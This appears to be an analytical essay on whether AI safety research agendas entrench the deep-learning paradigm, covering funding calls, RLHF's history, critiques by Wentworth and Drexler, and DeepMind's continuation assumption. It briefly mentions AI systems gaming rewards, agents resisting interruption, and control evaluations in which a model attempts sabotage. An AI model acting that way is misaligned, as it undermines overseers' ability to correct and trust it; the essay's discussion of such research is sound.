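# Do AI safety research agendas entrench the dominant machine learning paradigm?

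## What a paradigm in AI is, and what it would mean to entrench one

AI safety research is technical work to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Most of it now concerns very large neural networks trained on enormous quantities of data, the same kind of system that the AI industry builds. Safety research brings money, able people and some respectability to the methods it covers, and some critics suspect that it thereby helps to entrench those methods at the expense of other ways to build intelligent machines. Others think that safety researchers are just following industry's lead. Much of the dispute depends on what "paradigm" means, and people in AI use the word rather loosely.

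### Paradigms in science and in AI

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn popularized the word "paradigm" in his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn held that a mature science alternates between long stretches of "normal science" and occasional revolutions. In normal science, researchers solve puzzles while taking for granted a body of theories, instruments, techniques and values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he used "paradigm" for that body of shared commitments and also, more narrowly, for the model achievements that later researchers imitate, such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions. A model achievement suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them, and it supplies the standard for judging proposed solutions. That standard matters a good deal for entrenchment, because researchers who judge all work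 by their own field's best examples will tend to find work from another tradition poor or irrelevant.

Kuhn thought that commitment to one approach helps a field make progress. Before a field has a paradigm, its rival schools spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals, and results accumulate slowly. But commitment also has drawbacks. Researchers ignore anomalies or explain them away for as long as they can, and when a revolution does come, the new paradigm can't explain some of what the old one could (philosophers call this "Kuhn-loss").

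Kuhn was writing about natural sciences such as physics and chemistry, and, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, did not see the same pattern in the social sciences. Much of AI is engineering, and several approaches have usually coexisted in it, so AI researchers tend to loosen the definition. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) treats a paradigm of AI testing as a framework that groups studies with similar methods, goals and assumptions, and warns that such groupings are not rigid. Similarly, a paradigm in AI is a shared way of building and judging work, made up of the standard methods, the results that serve as examples, and the problems that people accept as worth solving.

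In AI, "paradigm" can mean a way to build systems, such as reinforcement learning, or a kind of system, such as an autonomous agent. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) calls the first a technique and the second an artefact. Engineers can build both agents, which act in an environment, and classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, by training a neural network or by writing logical rules. A safety problem may come from the artefact or from the technique. Operators may be unable to interrupt an agent that has a reason to keep going, more or less however engineers built it. The difficulty of working out a system's reasons from millions of learned numbers comes with neural networks, and it affects classifiers as much as agents. Research on interrupting agents might therefore remain useful after a change of technique that made work on reading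 neural networks obsolete.

### The current paradigm and its alternatives

The current paradigm is to train large neural networks, using learning and search, and to improve them with more computation, more data and better algorithms. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the connections until the network's outputs do well at some objective. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Earlier language models were mostly good for the one task they were trained on, such as translation. Burden (2023) explains in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that developers can adapt a pretrained model to many tasks, either by training it a little further or just by describing the task in the input. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a reward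 when the result is good, and learns to act in ways that earn more reward.

Companies probably stick with the approach because its returns are predictable. In the "scaling laws" that Burden describes, multiplying the size of the network, the data and the computation by *x* multiplies performance by *x* raised to a constant between 0 and 1, where performance means roughly how well the model predicts text. If the constant were 0.1, a tenfold increase in all three would improve performance by about 26 per cent, and a hundredfold increase by about 58 per cent. Those are poor returns per unit of computation, but a company can estimate them before it spends the money, and some of the trends have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

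An alternative paradigm is an approach to machine intelligence that does not rest mainly on scaled-up neural network training. The main ones are these:

- Symbolic systems apply logical rules to explicit symbols, and they were prominent in early AI. Neuro-symbolic systems join that kind of reasoning to neural networks; *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) gives the example of DeepProbLog, a probabilistic logic language with neural components.
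- Probabilistic programs describe how some data could have come about, uncertainty included, and compute which explanations the evidence favours.
- Evolutionary methods keep a population of candidate solutions, vary them, and breed from the best.
- Brain-modelled designs copy biological brains far more closely than today's neural networks do. The extreme case is whole brain emulation, a working simulation of an entire brain, which *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes as arguably safer than current systems because it would have closer parallels with human cognition.
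- Formally specified systems come with a mathematical statement of what counts as safe and a proof that the system meets it, or at least that the risk stays below some threshold. Such proofs are hard to give for deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), because nobody understands well enough how the trained network reasons.

The last of these is the clearest case of safety by design, which means choosing a method of building AI because its safety is easier to show, instead of trying to make an existing kind of system safe. The items overlap, for example in the neuro-symbolic hybrids.

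The dominant approach to AI has changed before. In a colloquium speech published by the University of Oxford (2026), the speaker recalled that people once expected AI to grow out of the theory of valid inference, and later out of the mathematics of probability. Neither became the foundation for building large language models. Neural networks were decades old before the hardware existed to make much use of them. This history does not mean that another change is coming, but it makes an approach's current standing weaker evidence of its potential.

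### What safety research is, and who sets its agendas

AI safety research is broader than its reputation suggests. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews papers on the containment of superintelligent machines, but also work on robustness to noisy data, resistance to deliberate attack and formal verification, which it compares to safety engineering in aviation and nuclear power. Other definitions are narrower. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) centres on the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and on research that could reduce the risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes technical safety research as work to make AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and limits itself mainly to general-purpose AI. That term covers any system that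 can do a wide range of tasks, whatever technique it is built with. In practice, the report's examples, language models and general-purpose agents, are products of large-scale neural network training.

A research agenda is a published list of the problems and methods that an organisation or funder thinks should come first. Academics write some of them, but three kinds of organisation have the means to put an agenda into practice. Laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ their own safety teams and control access to their most capable models. Philanthropic funders decide which academics and non-profit groups receive grants. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models and pay for outside research. Laboratories have good reason to want safety work on the systems they sell, and so do government institutes, because the public uses those systems.

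### Three claims about entrenchment

To entrench the current paradigm is to make it more dominant, or harder to replace, than it would otherwise have been. Deep learning dominates AI, and most safety researchers study it, but both could be true without either having caused the other. To show entrenchment, a critic has to say what AI would look like if safety researchers had spent their time and money differently.

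Whether safety research entrenches a paradigm can depend on whether we compare the present with a world that has no safety research or with one in which the same money went to several approaches. If industry would have scaled up neural networks regardless, removing safety research changes very little, but spreading the same grants more widely might have kept a neglected line of work going. People who argue about entrenchment often do not say which comparison they have in mind, and this may explain some of their disagreement.

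They also tend to treat three separate claims as one. The weakest is that safety research is narrow, with its papers, grants and jobs concentrated on one kind of system. Anyone can check this by counting them, and it implies nothing about the rest of AI.

A stronger claim is that safety research narrows AI research as a whole. To support this claim, one would have to show how the narrowing happens. For example, safety grants might draw students away from other approaches, or safety techniques might make neural networks more useful and so attract more investment to them.

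The remaining claim, about products and rules, is that safety research makes deployed systems harder to replace. For example, if regulators adopt safety tests written for language models, a company with a very different kind of system might have no recognised way to show that its system is safe, even if it is safer than the language models.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A small and very narrow safety field might have no measurable effect on AI research, which is much larger. A varied field might still help entrench deployed systems if only its work on language models reached regulators.

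### Path dependence and lock-in

Economists have worked out how a technique can stay dominant for reasons other than merit. Puffert's *Path Dependence* defines path dependence as the dependence of outcomes on the path of earlier outcomes, and not just on present conditions. The standard railway gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from the coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. Over half of the world's railway routes use it, although engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge. Three conditions produce this kind of persistence: the parts of a system have to fit one another, a technique grows more valuable as more people use it, and investments are hard to undo. The end state is lock-in, where a design stays dominant even if a better one exists. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how lock-in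 can happen even when everyone chooses sensibly. In one version of the model, technique A is worth 10 to its first adopter and 19 after ninety adoptions, while technique B is worth 4 at first and 31 after ninety. The first adopter picks A, and so does everyone after, because A's value keeps rising while B's stays at 4. B is never adopted, although it would have matched A after thirty adoptions and then overtaken it.

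Economists disagree about how often this happens outside a model. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that "path dependence" can refer to a harmless accident of history, a choice that looks wrong only in hindsight, or an error that people could have recognised and avoided. They counted only the avoidable error as a market failure, and they doubted that such errors are common, because anyone who can foresee B's later payoffs stands to profit by subsidising its first users. Puffert replies that foresight about new techniques is usually poor. That seems right for AI, where nobody knows how most of the alternatives would perform with a budget like that of a leading language model. A critic can therefore reasonably say that heavy early investment has made a fair comparison too expensive to run, but not that AI has locked in an inferior method,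 because that would require knowing how the comparison would have come out.

### From idealised agents to language models

Safety research began with theory about idealised agents rather than with neural networks. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Both used decision theory to ask what an agent that maximises expected utility would do with great power and a badly chosen goal. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence deliberately left open how anyone would build it. The theory therefore favoured no particular technique, but nearly all of it assumed that the system would be an agent. Burden observes that this assumption mirrored a wider trend in AI research towards modelling AI systems as rational agents.

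Deep learning took off in 2012, once hardware allowed researchers to train much larger networks. Two years later, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* drew attention and money to AI safety. According to Burden, safety research had been largely theoretical and became increasingly empirical just after this. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) analysed the field's publications statistically and found a significant increase in activity from 2015.

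The landmark paper of this turn is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities. It framed five problems so that machine learning researchers could work on them straight away: avoiding harmful side effects, stopping a system from gaming its reward, supervising behaviour that is impractical to check in full, exploring safely, and coping with inputs unlike the training data. In Kuhn's terms, it offered puzzles and a familiar way to approach them. Test environments followed, including AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple simulated worlds in which the leading reinforcement learning algorithms of the time performed very poorly.

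*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists the period's agendas, and their titles show a drift toward specific machine learning methods. Yudkowsky's institute published "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" in 2014 and "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" in 2016. By 2018 researchers at DeepMind had proposed "Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling", which names a particular way to train a system. Meanwhile, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had coined the term "prosaic alignment" for safety research that assumes developers will build advanced AI with roughly today's methods. Language models then gave researchers doing this work a general-purpose system to experiment on. Some trained models to summarise whole books by breaking the job into pieces that a person could check, and others examined individual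 units inside networks to see what they had learned.

A minority carried on with agent foundations, mathematical research on goals and reasoning that does not depend on how engineers build the system. Critch and Krueger organised their agenda around a property they called prepotence, roughly the power to transform the world in ways that humans could not stop, so that the agenda would remain useful "even as AI paradigms might shift". In 2019 Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, accepted that the early landmark papers had to concentrate on specific designs, but argued that a maturing field should also look at less fashionable ones. They were partly concerned about transfer, the extent to which safety findings about one kind of AI system hold for another. *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety* repeats a comparison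 with someone trying to solve car safety problems in the age of the horse and buggy, when many of the pressing problems were about horses.

This history is compatible with at least four positions. One is that safety agendas entrench deep learning by steering people, money and legitimacy towards it. Another is that safety research follows a paradigm that industry chose for its own reasons, and would switch if industry did. A third is that safety concerns help sustain other approaches, because people who distrust neural networks have a reason to fund alternatives. The fourth is that a familiar paradigm is safer than a new one, so some entrenchment, if it is happening, may not be bad.

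## The view that safety agendas entrench deep learning

Critics who hold this view argue that funders, companies, teachers and regulators each make reasonable choices about safety that together favor neural networks. They rarely accuse anyone of wanting this outcome. They describe five ways it could happen: funders ask for work on neural networks, safety techniques make neural networks better products, newcomers learn about no other kind of system, visible safety work makes further scaling look responsible, and regulators come to rely on tests that researchers designed for language models.

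### Wrong problems, or too few kinds of AI

Some critics think safety researchers study the wrong problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth compared most of the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. He means that researchers prefer problems on which they can make visible progress to problems that may decide whether humanity survives. Someone could accept this criticism and still expect advanced AI to be a neural network.

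Other critics think the field neglects whole kinds of AI. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has long argued for other ways to organise advanced AI, made this criticism in answer to *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?*, a question posted on an online forum in October 2025. He accused the field of "unconditional anthropomorphism", by which he means the unexamined assumption that any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal, a single actor with one viewpoint and a stake in its own survival. Evolution made animals that way, but engineers don't have to build AI that way. Drexler counts even the rational agents of decision theory as anthropomorphic, since people invented them as idealised models of human beings. He thinks some of the vast range of designs the field has neglected could be safer and more useful.

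Drexler's complaint is more about the kind of system being built than the technique used to build it. A collection of narrow AI services under human direction could consist entirely of neural networks, and the complaint applies to agent foundations at least as well as to research on language models. It supports the charge that safety researchers have entrenched the agent as a design. To show that they have also entrenched deep learning, a critic needs a further argument about grants, products, careers or rules.

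The definition of AI safety doesn't seem to be what excludes alternatives to deep learning. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition, on which research belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. Building a safer kind of AI would qualify. They argue that this definition is in tension with how researchers and organisations talk about the field.

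### Calls for proposals

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is by a wide margin the largest funder of AI safety research. In August 2021 it posted a draft call for alignment projects and invited comments, but warned that it was "unlikely to add or remove research directions at this stage". In the final call that autumn, it sought "projects working with deep learning systems", explaining that it was "focused on scenarios where advanced AI systems are built out of large neural networks". Applicants had to fit one of four directions: measuring risks, getting better training signals from human feedback, interpretability (working out how a network works internally), and making systems truthful and honest. Truthful systems were also supposed to do well on standard benchmarks. Open Philanthropy offered to pay for access to the service through which OpenAI let customers fine-tune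 its larger models, so some of the grant money may have gone to a leading laboratory.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas, from jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developers' rules) to the theory of why trained networks generalise as they do. Applicants could work on something other than large language models (LLMs), but every project had to "either study LLMs or have insights that are plausibly transferable to LLMs". This is looser than the 2021 wording, because someone could study a small symbolic system if the lesson might carry over. Relevance to LLMs still determines whether a result matters, and setting that kind of standard is roughly what Kuhn thought a paradigm does.

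Open Philanthropy marked eight of the areas as favourites and warned that it would set a high bar for three others. These three were the most open to a different approach: the design of more transparent architectures, conceptual work on AI risk (including foundational research on agency), and "moonshots", or entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligence. According to Open Philanthropy's detailed guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), transparent architectures and conceptual work had "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and moonshots had failed to make clear progress. The guide adds that in all three areas, Open Philanthropy's staff "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals".

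Open Philanthropy required even applicants with a new architecture to plan on eventually building a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a very small open model. For moonshot proposals to change how developers train AI, it preferred ideas with some chance of matching the efficiency of current language models, though it would also consider more expensive ones.

The admission about expertise is the critics' best evidence. A funder that can't judge an approach won't fund much of it, so few people become expert in it, and the funder has nobody to ask or hire the next time. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* hints at how this might perpetuate itself. MATS is a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, and some of its mentors are the funder's grantmakers. A fellow may draft a section of a future call under a mentor's guidance. The fellow is supposed to consult many outside experts,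 which should help, but the mentor presumably strongly influences which experts seem worth consulting.

Open Philanthropy has a good reply, which is that in 2025 it thought AI might automate most knowledge work within a few years, and an approach that needs two decades to mature would then come too late to help. It told applicants that its list of research areas was biased towards those its evaluators knew, expected to fund some work outside the list, and offered planning grants of three or six months for moonshots. Its doubts about the tractability of other approaches also rest on their track record, which may justify those doubts.

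A call for proposals limited to deep learning entrenches the paradigm only if the money draws people away from other approaches. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists David Bau at Northeastern University, Surya Ganguli at Stanford and Roger Grosse at Toronto among the recipients under the 2021 call. All three already worked on neural networks, so the grants probably moved them from one deep learning topic to another. People who saw the wording and never applied matter more to the critics' argument, but they are very hard to find.

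Other funders use similar language. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) invites research on risks from "frontier AI systems", a phrase that specifies no technique but currently means large neural networks.

Companies also give grants that researchers can spend only on the company's own services. On 24 August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which had just released two models that anyone can download and modify, offered up to $50,000 for safety research on such models. According to *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the company pays the grants in credits on Tinker, its platform for fine-tuning models. The suggested projects suit the platform. For example, researchers might fine-tune a model for defensive cybersecurity and measure how much its offensive skills also improve, or look for safeguards that survive fine-tuning meant to remove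 them.

Researchers can't spend Tinker credits on other kinds of work, such as hiring a logician. Anyone who accepts the credits learns the company's tools and writes code for them, which makes it harder to switch later. In the company's defence, it deliberately left the list of topics open, and many academics can't otherwise afford the computing time that large models need. The credits entrench deep learning only if they draw in people who would otherwise have studied another kind of system.

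### Techniques that improve the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-documented case of a safety technique that helped to sell neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed a problem with ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs a formula for the reward. Nobody knows how to write one for a task such as cleaning a table, and if researchers write a crude formula, the system often satisfies it without doing what they wanted.

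Their method runs three processes at once. An agent acts in its environment and learns to collect as much predicted reward as it can. A person looks at pairs of clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices. If the reward model's predictions add up to *R*(A) over clip A and *R*(B) over clip B, the probability that the person prefers A is taken to be

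exp(*R*(A)) / [exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B))].

This is much like the Elo system for rating chess players. A lead of 1 in predicted reward means a 73 per cent chance that the person picks A, and a lead of 2 means 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's actual choices, which gives the agent a reward to pursue that nobody wrote down. People only had to give feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

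Christiano and colleagues pursued this work for both safety and usefulness. In the same introduction, they cited worries about misaligned AI and wrote that doing without a well-specified reward would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". They also acknowledged a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings and preferences, some of which relied on hand-coded features. They claimed scaling the idea up to deep reinforcement learning as their key contribution. Critics could cite this as a clear example of entrenchment, since an idea that did not depend on deep learning became a deep learning technique, partly for the sake of safety.

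In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano described how the technique reached the market. He recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it could work, because more ambitious safety schemes, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, needed the same ingredients. A first attempt with a language model in 2017 did not look promising. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for production, and some of his colleagues began to put it into OpenAI's products. OpenAI then used RLHF to train ChatGPT, released in late 2022.

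In 2023, Christiano judged that the early work had been worth it. He thought that RLHF did not yet matter much to profits, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually anyway. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

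A commenter found this hard to believe, arguing that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved too, and that OpenAI had made ChatGPT far easier for ordinary people to use. The disagreement shrank once they compared figures. The commenter had in mind total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is 2 to 5 per cent, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks, while the commenter thought ChatGPT had brought it eight to sixteen weeks closer.

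The commenter later offered Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot of early 2023 as an example of what companies could achieve without RLHF. This example would be good evidence, but it relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the system.

Both of them were estimating speed, but entrenchment depends on how much RLHF raised the value of neural networks relative to other approaches. A delay of a few weeks could accompany a large effect on that relative value or almost none. Critics could argue that RLHF helped turn pretrained models, which only continue text, into assistants that people would pay for. On this account, the revenue went into larger models, which made the next round of safety techniques more valuable. This resembles Arthur's model of competing technologies, in which each adoption makes the leading technology more attractive.

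Christiano's point about replacement is probably the best answer. He credited ChatGPT to a team under John Schulman and thought they would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without him. If so, neural networks would have gained the same advantage slightly later. Christiano thought that helping to train language models in the first place was a better argument against safety researchers than RLHF.

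### Training and careers

Many people now enter AI safety through short programmes outside ordinary degrees. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that a close-knit group of donors funds many of these programmes, including MATS and ARENA. The donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving. ARENA's course starts with the basics of neural networks and goes on to interpretability, reinforcement learning and the evaluation of language models. The course suits someone who wants a job at a leading laboratory, but a graduate may never have encountered a probabilistic program.

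Research fashions further narrow the range of approaches. The publication Transformer describes a surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that established academics joined in because students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

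*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) studies the AI safety community from outside, as a culture that produces knowledge. It examines the community's web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions, and concludes that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. The study opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, decides to devote a career to AI risk, takes a job building large language models, and reads safety papers in the evenings. In this example, concern about AI leads the student to become an engineer working within the current paradigm.

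We don't know what the student would have done without hearing of AI safety, and a computer science undergraduate might well have ended up building language models anyway. Ahmed and colleagues also focused more on the community's influence on public debate and policy than on its choice of techniques, so their study is better evidence that the field is close-knit than that it narrows AI research.

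Wentworth argues that selection could narrow a field even without bad teaching or funding. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on a hard problem, how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows even where people can't check. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is making no progress and leaves for policy work. Bob works on AI debate and gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills up with people like Bob. Wentworth grants that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, but nothing in the process ensures that they are.

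He also describes a more psychological pattern, in which a newcomer glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to begin, and finds a good excuse to go back to an easier version. He blames recruitment through student clubs for much of this, and would rather bring in people with about the technical skill of a physics postdoc.

Wentworth supports the argument with invented characters and personal experience, and gives no counts of who stays and who leaves. One later reviewer objected that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars, and that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible attention to problems researchers can solve. Another found his description of incentives insightful but doubted that researchers always need to work directly on the hardest problem.

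Wentworth applies the argument only to problems, but it extends naturally to techniques. Bob can download an open model and have a result in weeks. Someone who suspects that a probabilistic program would be safer may first have to build one useful enough for its safety to matter, and a short grant will usually run out before then.

### Legitimacy

Wentworth applies the same reasoning to companies. Suppose the head of a laboratory wants to be first to build human-level AI and also needs a safety strategy. One expert believes alignment is so hard that nobody should race. Another holds views that can be stretched to permit racing. The laboratory head adopts a version of the second expert's views as the official company position and keeps racing. Everyone involved may be sincere, and the resulting safety research may be good, but it has also become a reason to continue.

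Transformer uses "safety-washing" for a cruder version, in which company leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic and then cite their own safety research as the reason they should be the ones to build it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* finds that older fears of machines outgrowing their designers similarly came with a promise of unimaginable benefits. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement behind much safety funding has grown too close to AI companies.

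The most specific evidence is about what companies publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be approved. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts of one company, but if they are accurate, outsiders see a flattering selection of its safety research.

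However, much safety research is terrible publicity. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy wrote that developers had so far failed to build models that reliably follow their safety specifications, and it offered money to people who could find new ways to make the models misbehave. It is also unclear what the critics would prefer. Christiano compared withholding useful safety techniques to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful enough for people to resent them more. He also doubted that visible flaws would push companies towards deeper solutions, because they could usually hide the flaws with an easier trick.

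The legitimacy argument lacks an example of an investor, regulator or large customer who would have held back without the reassurance. Such people may exist, but a company that can show strong revenue growth probably doesn't need safety research to attract capital.

### Tests, standards and laws

Rules could entrench deep learning even after researchers had lost interest in it, because legislatures and standards bodies revise them slowly. Many safety tests, such as those for jailbreaks, presuppose a language model. In a control evaluation, another example, a red team gets a model to attempt sabotage while a blue team tries to prevent or detect it. Neither test would reveal much about a planning system that applies logical rules and takes no instructions in English.

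The laws cover a broader range of AI techniques than the tests do. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and its explanatory recitals list logic- and knowledge-based approaches alongside machine learning. Programs that only execute rules written by people fall outside the Act. Its data-quality requirements for high-risk systems are lighter for symbolic systems than for neural networks, because they apply to training, validation and test data when a provider trains a model, but only to test data when the system involves no training.

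The Act's chapter on general-purpose models is more obviously about large neural networks. Its definition mentions, as one possibility, training on large amounts of data by self-supervision, which is how language models learn to predict text. Developers face extra duties if their model poses "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that it does once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A capable system that needed little training would not be presumed to pose systemic risk, though the European Commission could still designate it. So this rule adds to the cost of scaling and, if anything, favours alternatives. Two other prominent frameworks contain little about technique. The risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST is voluntary, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI.

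The critics have a stronger case about how a company would demonstrate compliance, because the ready-made tests are mostly for language models. Proposals to raise the field's standards can also focus on neural networks. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) sets out eight principles for trustworthy safety claims and maps them onto the NIST framework, the ISO standard and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A principle such as independent verification applies to any kind of system. But Navaie plans to study alignment researchers' current practices by sampling papers on RLHF, red-teaming and safety evaluation, mechanistic interpretability, and robustness, and most work on those topics is about neural networks.

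Stricter standards might nonetheless hurt deep learning more than competing approaches. Navaie wants safety claims to cover the worst case instead of the average, and points to commercial aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, though he doesn't propose that number for AI. Nobody can currently prove a useful worst-case bound for a large language model, so a regulator who insisted on one would give developers a strong reason to build something else.

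## The view that safety research follows the paradigm and does not drive it

Many safety researchers accept that their field concentrates on neural networks but deny that this helps keep neural networks dominant. In their view, companies and investors decide what kind of AI gets built, and anyone who wants to make AI safe has to study that kind.

### Christiano's argument for prosaic alignment

The classic statement of this view is a November 2016 essay by Paul Christiano. In *"Prosaic AI alignment": 10 years later*, Morgan S (2026) credits the essay with helping to make prosaic alignment more or less the field's standard way of thinking, "even if people forgot the original arguments".

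Christiano considered whether people might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as a human in all areas, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. They would probably train it by reinforcement learning, and nobody knew how to train such a system to pursue human wishes instead of some easily calculated reward. He put the chance of this "prosaic" AGI at more than 10 per cent. He thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research anyway, more because of where the work would be useful than because of how likely this kind of AGI was.

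One reason was that researchers could start immediately. The alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on details such as the network's architecture, so waiting would gain little. Christiano gave an upper limit on the gain. Suppose each possible design needs a completely different safety method, and the most likely design has a one-in-four chance of being the real one. Someone who bets on that design will be right a quarter of the time, so knowing the design in advance would make the work at most four times as efficient.

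Another reason was timing. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if powerful AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later. Even if the chance of an early arrival were only one in five, those cases would then account for about 70 per cent of the expected value of the work. They are also the cases in which AGI is most likely to be prosaic, because there is less time to discover anything else.

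Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano answered that showing a problem has no solution is very hard, and that strong evidence of infeasibility would be extremely useful. He thought AI researchers would probably need such evidence before they seriously considered another way to build AI. If he was right, and aligning neural networks is infeasible, then safety research on them is also the most likely way to turn AI researchers away from them.

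MIRI also hedged in a 2016 talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, which presented a new project on the premise that future AGI might share many qualities with the machine learning systems of the time.

Christiano's argument supports putting a large share of effort into neural networks, but not neglecting everything else. He rated the possibility it concerns at more than 10 per cent, yet the argument seems to have become a default. But neural networks have improved enormously since 2016, so the possibility is much more likely now than it looked then, and it justifies a larger share of effort.

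### Google DeepMind's continuation assumption

Google DeepMind gives the most explicit recent version of this view. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) bases the company's safety agenda partly on the assumption that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way to make AI more capable for the foreseeable future, which it calls the "current paradigm continuation assumption". It defines the paradigm broadly, including the tools and agents that developers build around language models, so a new network architecture would not violate the assumption. The paper's examples of violations are systems that hardly learn at all and uploaded human minds.

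They make the assumption because they find it plausible that someone will develop powerful AI by 2030. They want "anytime" safety measures, which a developer could quickly add to the existing training process if necessary. They acknowledge that other safety approaches could provide stronger theoretical guarantees, but they are unsure whether those would be ready in time.

The assumption could fail because progress stalls or because a new paradigm takes over. Shah and colleagues make six claims, the first three against a stall and the others against a takeover:

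1. Computation, data and better algorithms drove past progress. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. Over roughly the same period, better algorithms halved the computation that a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.
2. These inputs can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for another five years. This would allow a training run in 2030 with about 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The analysis they rely on found that electricity, chips, data and the time a network takes to process each batch of data would probably not prevent it. Such a run might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but pay for human labour makes up over half of world output, so the incentive to automate is huge.
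3. Scaling will keep making AI more capable. The argument here is mostly the track record, and they admit some uncertainty.
4. The current paradigm has a first-mover advantage in capital and expertise. Companies have committed themselves to hardware that a new paradigm could not use as efficiently, and those commitments are costly to change. Workers have acquired matching skills. In 2023 alone, AI-related courses on the teaching platform Coursera attracted 6.8 million enrolments.
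5. As long as the current paradigm delivers progress, there is less incentive to invest in alternatives. Research on an unproven approach is riskier and takes longer to pay off, and a switch could strand the existing investments.
6. No mature alternative is close. Shah and colleagues don't know of even a nascent one that is nearly competitive, although they add that they can't know the whole field and that history contains many paradigm shifts.

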